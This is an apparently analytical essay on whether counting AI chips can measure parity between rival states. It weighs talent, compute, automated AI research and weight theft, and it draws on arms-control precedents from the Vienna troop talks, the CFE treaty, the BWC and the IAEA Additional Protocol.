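The data are weak in either case. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant,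 because the equation's constant would absorb the error, but if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, both results could be distorted. The labour figures include all staff, not just researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The higher estimate also depends on how prices are measured. With another method of calculating the cost of compute, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1 and so in the range for complements. With only data from 2020 onwards, it is 1.49, with a margin of error that extends well below 1. The estimates based on frontier experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13 in every version, though the assumption of a constant number of experiments may partly explain this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive".

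### Why judgement can matter even if numbers do not

Even if the elasticity were zero, talent would still matter at equal hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model of frontier experiments, the number of useful experiments also depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small ones. If a team can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment would take.

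Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed. But if one state's researchers could trust experiments half as large as those their rivals needed, they would get twice as many useful experiments from the same chips. Hiring more people of average ability might add nothing, while a few people with a better sense of which results will hold at scale could help as much as a second set of data centres. That sense is tacit know-how, which a count of chips or researchers would not capture.

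*TasteVal* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that more thinking can reduce the need for experiments, although its researcher was an AI system. It tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the system could not idle between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its "compute multiplier", a measure of how much it gets out of the computing it uses, rose as it reasoned more. An AI system's reasoning also uses chips, so this experiment partly exchanged one use of compute for another, whereas a hardware count doesn't include any of the thinking that people do.

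### Cheap inventions with expensive benefits

The history of AI methods gives a more direct idea of how many chips a talented team needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in its V3 model. All of them concern pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each, it estimates the computing behind the experiments in the original paper. Dividing its hardware figures by 1,000 trillion operations per second, the speed it assumes for an H100, gives the last column here:

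| Innovation | What it does | Operations used in experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the model at a stable size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training across chips | Negligible | 50 |
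| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine of the 36 used almost no operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these, such as ZeRO, still needed many chips at once.

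These figures suggest that a good team could still invent a lot under a cap on hardware, and that American export controls have not stopped China from developing new algorithms, as the catalogue concludes. But the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5 times a year, and hardware in general about 2.1 times. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. Even that is a small fraction of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so a state with enough chips to train such a model would have enough for the research.

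The catalogue probably understates the compute that went into these innovations. It leaves out failed experiments that never reached a paper, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, the inventors had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, researchers would presumably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need fewer chips. A cap might therefore prevent fewer innovations than the historical figures imply.

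Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much individual innovations contributed to the 22,000-fold improvement in *algorithmic efficiency* that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance.

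They started with small models, removing or replacing modern components and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the design the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

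Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimated that the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer raised efficiency by a factor of 352. They estimated that a later change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data raised it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct.

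The factor of 352 is uncertain because the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when extended to frontier models. The experiments also left out methods introduced after 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models. But the general point that some methods help much more at large scale seems well supported.

The Transformer appears in both studies. Its inventors tested it on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as an H100, but developers with enormous clusters benefited most from it. Two states under the same generous hardware cap would both have enough chips to exploit such an invention, so the advantage would go to whichever had the method. Google published the Transformer, so both the United States and China benefited. If a company kept the next such invention secret,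 a higher cap would make the secret more valuable.

A method that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less valuable. Scher says the extent to which compute limits frontier research is "not publicly established". The evidence so far suggests that talent probably adds something when hardware is equal, but does not show whether doubling a state's talent would raise its research output by a tenth or by a half.

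### Asking researchers what they lack

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, CSET asked researchers which input limited them and found that compute was not the main constraint for most. CSET therefore warned policymakers in a 2023 report that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked researchers in the United States about the project that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. When asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute.

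The question about budgets is more relevant to substitution than the question about importance. If people and chips were perfect complements, researchers could rate both as essential but would want to spend extra money on whichever was scarcer. In 2022, people were usually the scarcer of the two.

The survey is a poor guide to the companies that matter most for parity. Two-thirds of the people who completed it worked at universities, and fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 researchers on CSET's contact lists responded. Respondents in industry had used about as much chip time on their largest projects as those at universities, so few of them can have been training frontier models. The heaviest users of compute were more worried about running short of it and more likely to spend extra money on it. Seventy-six per cent of all respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute.

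Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations. Compute may improve research, but successful researchers may also find it easier to get compute, and the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities, using the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and bombing in the Second World War. These losses were unrelated to the quality of the researchers' work. A 10% loss of human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations,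 and departments recovered. Losing the most eminent scientists was particularly damaging.

If AI research worked like mid-century science, a state that lost a tenth of its researchers would suffer far more than one that lost a tenth of its data centres. But AI research needs much more equipment. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated from 151 computer-vision models that research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research generally.

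The type of equipment matters too. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition, 2021) summarises a study by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists recovered quickly after losing generic equipment, but their output fell substantially and did not recover when they lost specialised equipment or materials they had created for a particular line of research.

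AI chips are generic in this sense, since one H100 is as good as another. This suggests that a state that can buy replacements would recover quickly from losing chips. German universities could eventually rebuild, and a scientist can order another microscope after a fire, but a state under export controls or a treaty ceiling cannot simply replace the chips it lacks. Both studies therefore probably understate how much a lasting shortage of compute would harm such a state's research.

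### How a difference in methods grows over time

A difference in research output matters more the longer it lasts, because each year's improvements build on the previous year's. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Estimates for pre-training range from 1.5 times a year for small models to about three times, and estimates for all stages of development range from 3.5 to ten times a year. These figures cover the whole field, and nobody has published separate rates for the United States and China.

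The following rates are therefore only an illustration. Suppose two states start level and keep equal hardware, but efficiency triples each year in one and doubles each year in the other. After t years, the leader gets (3/2)^t times as much from each chip as the other state. If the slower state can also copy the leader's methods after six months, the gap can never exceed the leader's progress over half a year, which is a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.7.

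| Years after the start | Leader's advantage without copying | Leader's advantage with copying after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.7 |

An efficiency advantage of 3.4 has the same effect on training as having 3.4 times as many chips. With copying, the gap stops growing after about 16 months, and the copying time then matters more than the difference between the two states' own rates of progress. If copying took a year, the advantage would settle at three. If it took six months but the leader's efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would settle at about 3.2.

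Actual lags seem to be short. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. If efficiency triples each year, that would correspond to a 1.3- to 2.1-fold efficiency advantage. Some of the gap exists because the Chinese companies had fewer chips, so their lag in methods alone could be shorter. An agreement that stopped distillation and kept researchers from moving might lengthen that lag.

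The elasticity of substitution, s, affects how likely such different rates are. If we assume that the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to research output, and ignore the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find, tripling efficiency each year instead of doubling it requires 1.58 times as much research. With equal compute, that would take about 2.3 times the research labour if s were 2.58, and 3.8 times if s were 0.5. If s were zero, no number of extra researchers would be enough, and only better judgement or more efficient use of the chips could produce the difference.

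### Adding the inputs into one score

If hardware alone is not enough, negotiators might try to combine all the inputs in an index. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries on AI this way, and the Critical and Emerging Technologies Index from Harvard's Belfer Center ranks them on AI and several other technologies. Both turn many indicators into scores, weight them and add them up.

Adding weighted scores assumes that inputs replace one another at fixed rates. If compute has a weight of 0.6 and people 0.2, a country can make up for one lost point on compute by gaining three points on people, whether it has thousands of researchers or hardly any. In the formula for R, this corresponds to r = 1, where the elasticity of substitution is infinite. Even Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate is only 2.58. With weighted scores, a country with excellent researchers and no chips could get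 a respectable total while being unable to train a model.

The weights can also decide who is ahead. Imagine two countries with these scores out of 100:

| | Compute | People | Data | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Country B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 46 | 51 |

Country A leads whenever the weight on compute is greater than the weight on people plus half the weight on data. Changing the weights can therefore change the ranking even if neither country gains or loses a chip or researcher. If the inputs were perfect complements, each country would be only as strong as its lowest score, so both would score 40 and be at parity.

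A published ranking can let readers try different weights, as Stanford's tool does, but a treaty needs one set, and each government would know in advance which weights favoured it. No measurement could settle which weights are right, because that depends on how inputs substitute for each other, which research on elasticities has left open. Governments would also argue over how to convert inputs to scores. A tenfold lead in chips might become 100 points against 10 on one scale and 60 against 40 on another.

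Prabhakar and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing the compute, economic conditions and talent of seven countries and the European Union side by side, without calculating a total. They do not combine estimates of talent into a ranking because the sources define AI occupations differently, and they warn that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of companies' chips. A parity agreement could also list the inputs separately, but the parties would then have to specify which differences they would tolerate.

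### Why negotiators might still count chips

Defenders of hardware counts can accept nearly all of this. They need only claim that compute is important, that governments can control it, and that limiting it does more good than waiting for a complete measure of capacity. Sastry and colleagues note that compute makes up a large share of frontier developers' costs, and that spending more on it has reliably produced more capable models. They cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that simple methods that can use more computing have repeatedly outperformed attempts to build human knowledge into AI systems. Compute also helps researchers test new ideas. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

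A cap on compute can even reduce the importance of the inputs it does not cover. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest gains from better methods appear only at large scale. Two states limited to small training runs would have less to fear from each other's secret methods than two states with an equal but very high cap. At the scale of the researchers' experiments, a state that still used the LSTM would have been at a disadvantage of about eight to 29 times, compared with hundreds of times at the scale of 2023. So the level of a hardware cap could matter as much as whether it is equal, though a low cap would also encourage both sides to look for methods that work well on few chips.

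The defence works for an agreement meant to slow both sides down or to prevent either from suddenly building far more data centres than the other. It does not support the stronger claim that two states with equal hardware are equally capable. With equal hardware, a state that gets 1.7 times as much from each chip as its rival can train the same model in about 60% of the time. Negotiators who wanted equal capacity would have to let the less efficient state have about 1.7 times as many chips. To set that ratio, they would need a current estimate of each side's efficiency, which developers have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

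## How automated research changes the count

So far, counts of talent have covered people and counts of hardware have covered machines. AI systems that do research blur this division because their labour comes from running models on chips. Part of a state's research labour then comes from data centres that inspectors could already count.

### Research labour from chips

An automated researcher, or *agent*, is a running copy of a model that can use a computer to read code, write programs and start experiments. The computing spent on running it is called *inference*, as opposed to training. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the labour that a developer gets this way as

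X = ν × Z

Z is the computing hardware assigned to running automated researchers, ν is the research work each unit of hardware does, and X is the resulting labour, measured in "researcher-equivalents". A chip count can measure Z, but ν depends on the model, and therefore on whose weights a state can use.

This labour helps only with tasks that AI can do. Economists often treat researchers as interchangeable units, and Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer-science students would then equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share α. With L human researchers, total research is

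R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The formula applies while α is at most X/(L + X). Above that, people help with the automated tasks too, and R is L + X.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary state whose human researchers count as 1 and whose chips supply the labour of 10.

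| | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.3 | 11 |
| Twice as many people | 7.3 | 12 |
| Twice as many chips | 4.8 | 20 |
| Same chips, model ten times as productive | 5.5 | 68 |

When AI can do half the tasks, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by 71%, and doubling the number of chips raises it by 11%. When AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, doubling researchers adds 9% and doubling chips adds 83%. As automation spreads, a count of researchers therefore becomes less informative and a count of chips more informative. But at the nine-tenths stage, a much better model adds more than doubling either, and neither count measures model quality.

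### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Most evidence on how far automation has gone comes from the developers themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the level just below full autonomy, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

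Outsiders cannot check this rise. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic published only total shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings. The weights could also mislead, because if they follow current staff time, a task will count for less once AI takes it over and people stop spending time on it.

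Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It also plans to embed evaluators from other organisations in the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees.

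OpenAI had made a similar claim eleven days earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announces an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. Before June, they had worked less time than the staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

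OpenAI's other figures suggest that its agents still depend heavily on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

Outside evidence is more limited and more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in four attempts at autonomous research, both in the taste needed to come up with good ideas and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate.

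Automating more work does not speed up research by the same amount. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Tadepalli's formula suggests why. If AI could do 26% of tasks and give no help with the rest, even unlimited chips could raise research to only 2.2 times what people would manage alone. The comparison is rough, because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, and Claude helps with many others.

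### Why the feedback loop may not yet sustain itself

Better models speed up the research that produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, a rise in algorithmic efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and in most industries the next one is harder. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find further improvements. Efficiency accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in its level increases the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects.

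Shortages of people, compute or good data could weaken the loop. People could be a bottleneck if AI systems can do only part of the research, for example because they choose problems badly. Compute could run short for experiments, for running the automated researchers, or for the large training runs needed to benefit from new methods. A lack of good data could also limit capability, though Cunningham and colleagues cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress gets more capability from the same data.

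Partial automation could also speed up progress only briefly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, but even making it free would cut the total by only half. Progress would then stall until AI systems could improve the other process too.

To judge whether the loop is strong enough today, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and check whether the result exceeds 1:

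return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a model's score rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, or about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles. For the product to exceed 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

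They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's own engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

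The survey answer is weak evidence because people judge their own productivity poorly. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and they believe the return has been rising. Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview, a newer model, did so 64% of the time in April 2026. No one has published how much developers spend on running automated researchers. In July, OpenAI said only that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

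The AI safety organisation Redwood Research also doubts the fourfold figure, but expects that a real gain of that size would have a larger effect. According to Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood guesses that speeding up research labour about fivefold would be enough. Both estimates depend on how far labour can make up for a shortage of chips (the elasticity of substitution), which is unsettled.

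Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, finds the loop closer to sustaining itself. In his model, AI systems must take over new tasks quickly enough that research doesn't have to wait for people to do them. They must also become efficient quickly enough at the tasks they already do, because the same chips have to cover more work as they take on new ones. He measures how fast AI systems take over tasks by the length of task they can complete, using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

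Both of his returns have to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and published estimates of how fast it is growing differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it may overstate the loop's strength.

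The result matters for parity because it determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Two states could have the same people and chips while one has slightly better methods. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress slows as methods improve, so the state behind advances faster in percentage terms and the gap narrows, even if that state copies nothing. If the loop is strong enough, the state ahead advances faster and the gap widens. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relatively small gaps in technical skill could then become large gaps in power between states.

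### Equal chips, unequal researchers

If both states have equally good models, automating research makes a hardware count more complete. Equal numbers of chips assigned to research provide equal amounts of AI labour, and neither state can increase its share by recruiting from abroad. A cap on chips would also cap AI labour, though it would not limit the hiring of people. AI labour could be a large part of the research workforce. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Anthropic alone runs about 30,000 agents at a time, though an agent is not equivalent to such a person.

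The same count becomes more misleading if one side's models are better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues represent the labour of automated researchers as C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is inference compute and γ is the value of better models relative to more copies. Earlier research implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 when C is the exponential of the Epoch score. A lead of n points on that score then multiplies the labour from each chip by e^(γn).

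| Lead in points | Labour per chip relative to rival, γ = 0.15 | Labour per chip relative to rival, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 |

A two-point lead would be about as large as the American advantage in top human researchers in 2022, which was 1.5 to one. The best models have gained roughly a point a month since early 2025, judging by the two Claude models above. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. At that pace, a state with only open models would get 30% to 55% as much AI labour from each chip as a state with the best closed models. The range for γ is uncertain because it combines results from two studies of different tasks and older models.

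A public score might not reveal such a lead, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A state could train a model to be exceptionally good at AI research, use it only inside its laboratories and release weaker models for others to test.

A count of chips also does not show how many are doing research, and a developer can reassign them within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted use of its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips OpenAI allotted to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI says that increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

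However, a cap on hardware could limit what better automated researchers achieve. They need chips for experiments, and some of the methods they invent may work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the state gets more compute. A state with much better automated researchers would soon reach that limit. Real methods probably depend less strictly on scale.

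### Know-how stored in weights

When an AI system learns to do research, some of the know-how that engineers carry in their heads ends up in the model's weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can use it without hiring the engineers. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits in a one-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in less than 15 minutes. A state that obtained the weights of a good automated researcher could put it to work almost immediately, unlike the Soviet designers who had a description of the American bomb. The state might also use it to work out what the weights do not contain, such as the recipe for training the next model.

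A developer can transfer this know-how by releasing a model, and a thief can take it by copying the file. Distillation is slower and less complete, because it conveys only the skill that appears in the model's answers. A copy may come without the engineers who keep the chips running, the records of failed experiments and the software around the model. It also goes out of date as the original owner trains better models.

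When a leading researcher moves from one rival state to the other, one side loses what the other gains. But when a state copies its rival's model weights, the rival keeps the original, so the copying state can match its rival's model quality but not exceed it. How much labour it gets from the copy depends on how many chips it has. With a tenth of the owner's hardware, it could run about a tenth as many automated researchers, while with equal hardware it could run as many as the owner and match their work until a better model appeared. Hardware parity therefore makes stolen weights more valuable to a state that would otherwise have fewer chips.

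Model weights also keep their research ability in storage, even after ten years, whereas engineers get out of practice. If an agreement halted research and later collapsed, a state could restart its automated researchers as soon as it had chips to run them. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. He therefore lists preventing the development and spread of systems that can do AI research as one measure that could support a halt.

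## Declaring researchers and research programmes to a rival

If a definition of parity included people, each state would have to report its researchers, or at least their number and their projects, and its rival would want to check the report. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had this problem with soldiers, who should be easier to count than researchers because they wear uniforms and live in barracks. The two sides negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 without agreeing on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had.

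### The troop talks in Vienna

The West defined parity as a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance in Central Europe, or 900,000 with air forces included. It insisted that the two sides first agree on current numbers, because these determined how many troops each would have to withdraw. In 1973 the West put NATO's ground forces in the area at 777,000 and the Warsaw Pact's at 925,000.

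The East gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops, over 150,000 fewer than the West then estimated. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, shows that to reach the ceiling, the East would have had to withdraw more than 260,000 troops by the Western estimate, but only 105,000 by its own. Eastern negotiators said that the alliances were already level, and at first proposed that both cut their forces by the same percentage. In 1978 they accepted the Western ceiling on condition that the West accept their data, which left the two sides with a shared definition of parity that they could not apply.

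The West and the East may have been counting different people. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone who did work that ground forces normally do. When both sides broke down their totals in 1978, the gap between their figures was largest for Soviet and Polish troops. The West then asked for figures for each division. The East replied that the West was using the dispute to learn how Eastern forces were organised, and the West could not promise that more detail would settle the matter. New figures in 1980 left a gap of about the same size.

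By the end of the decade, Soviet leaders thought there was little left to hide. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, an East German record from July 1988, reports that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitrii Iazov, told his allies that the enemy knew their strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He argued that Western intelligence would expose a published figure that was too low, and inspectors would expose one that was too high. An error of 10,000 men is a small fraction of the 150,000 in dispute, so if Iazov was right, better intelligence alone would not have ended the argument.

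The two sides still disagreed after the Warsaw Pact published detailed troop figures in January 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, the Pact counted 3.57 million personnel on its side and 3.66 million on NATO's, which is rough parity. NATO counted 3.09 million for the Pact and 2.21 million for itself, a Pact lead of 1.4 to one. The counts differed mainly because the Pact included sailors and airmen and NATO did not. NATO had about twice as many sailors in and around Europe. Each alliance had chosen the counting rule that best supported its case, and the United States and China could be expected to do the same with researchers.

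### Binding limits on tanks, looser ones on troops

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that month that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics." The negotiators who met in Vienna from March 1989 largely took this approach. Their Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set legally binding limits on five kinds of equipment: tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A separate accord of July 1992, the *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces*, covers troops and is only politically binding.

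Each country chose its own troop ceiling under the accord, which was not meant to produce parity. Russia's ceiling was 1,450,000 and the United States' was 250,000. The ceilings were generous. When they took effect in November 1995, Russia declared 818,471 troops in the area and the United States declared 107,166. Poland declared 233,870 against a ceiling of 234,000, but few other countries were so close to theirs. Armenia, Georgia and Belarus reported nothing.

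The accord also avoided the old dispute about data by not requiring the parties to agree on one another's numbers. Each country sends the others a report every December, and receiving a report does not imply accepting it. Once the ceilings were in force, the reports had to give the location and strength of units down to brigade or regiment level. For strength, countries reported each unit's authorised peacetime strength, which only approximates the number of people serving in it.

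Inspectors who came to count tanks could also compare reported troop numbers with what they found, but they had no right to assemble the troops and count them. Their hosts had to tell them how many people served in the units at the site and explain any difference from the last report. Inspectors could ask which buildings were barracks or dining halls, and could add written comments on troop numbers to their findings.

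The accord also has a useful provision against relabelling. A government could have lowered its total by moving a regiment to an organisation outside the limits, such as an internal security force, so it had to announce any such move and keep counting the troops for at least a year. It then had to give notice again before excluding them, and supply supporting information if another country asked.

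An AI agreement could likewise combine binding limits on chips with a political commitment to report on researchers. Inspectors already visiting data centres could ask who worked there. However, researchers can use a data centre from another city or country, so they are less closely tied to it than soldiers are to their units and bases. Agreements that asked governments to declare research are a closer precedent.

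### Staff numbers without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed, as a political commitment, to exchange information every year. The United Nations' *How to submit* lists the forms now in use, one of which covers national research and development programmes for defence against biological weapons.

For each main facility in such a programme, a government uses the form to report the total number of staff, divided into military and civilian, and into scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff. It also reports their scientific disciplines, roughly how many contractors work there, the laboratory space at each level of containment, who pays for the work, and what the staff published in the past year. The only people it has to name are those who wrote the published papers. A form for AI laboratories could use most of these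 headings, with computing power in place of laboratory space.

The record of declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention is poor. Until about 2020, fewer than half of the convention's members filed a declaration in a typical year. The Soviet Union filed from 1987 onwards while continuing its secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992 on the form for past activities.

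Other members can ask questions about a declaration but have no routine right to visit the laboratory. According to the Acronym Institute, the exchange of declarations was so ineffective that in 1991 members began work on a legally binding protocol to monitor compliance. That effort collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Members are still discussing the subject, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes compliance and verification among the topics in the group's mandate.

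### Research projects with a right of access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. For a long time its inspectors mostly visited sites where governments had declared such material, and in the 1980s Iraq ran a weapons programme that they largely did not see. The agency responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can accept in addition to its existing agreement.

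A country that does so must describe research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle, and say where it takes place, even if the work uses no nuclear material. This covers work that the government funds, authorises or controls. For private work, the government must make every reasonable effort to report research on the most sensitive processes, such as enriching uranium. It must also report its plans for the next ten years. It does not have to list the researchers.

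The duty to declare can lead a government to discover what its own scientists have done. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, South Korea reported that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier. The government said it had not known. A government could also have incomplete knowledge of private AI laboratories, so an honest declaration might still be wrong.

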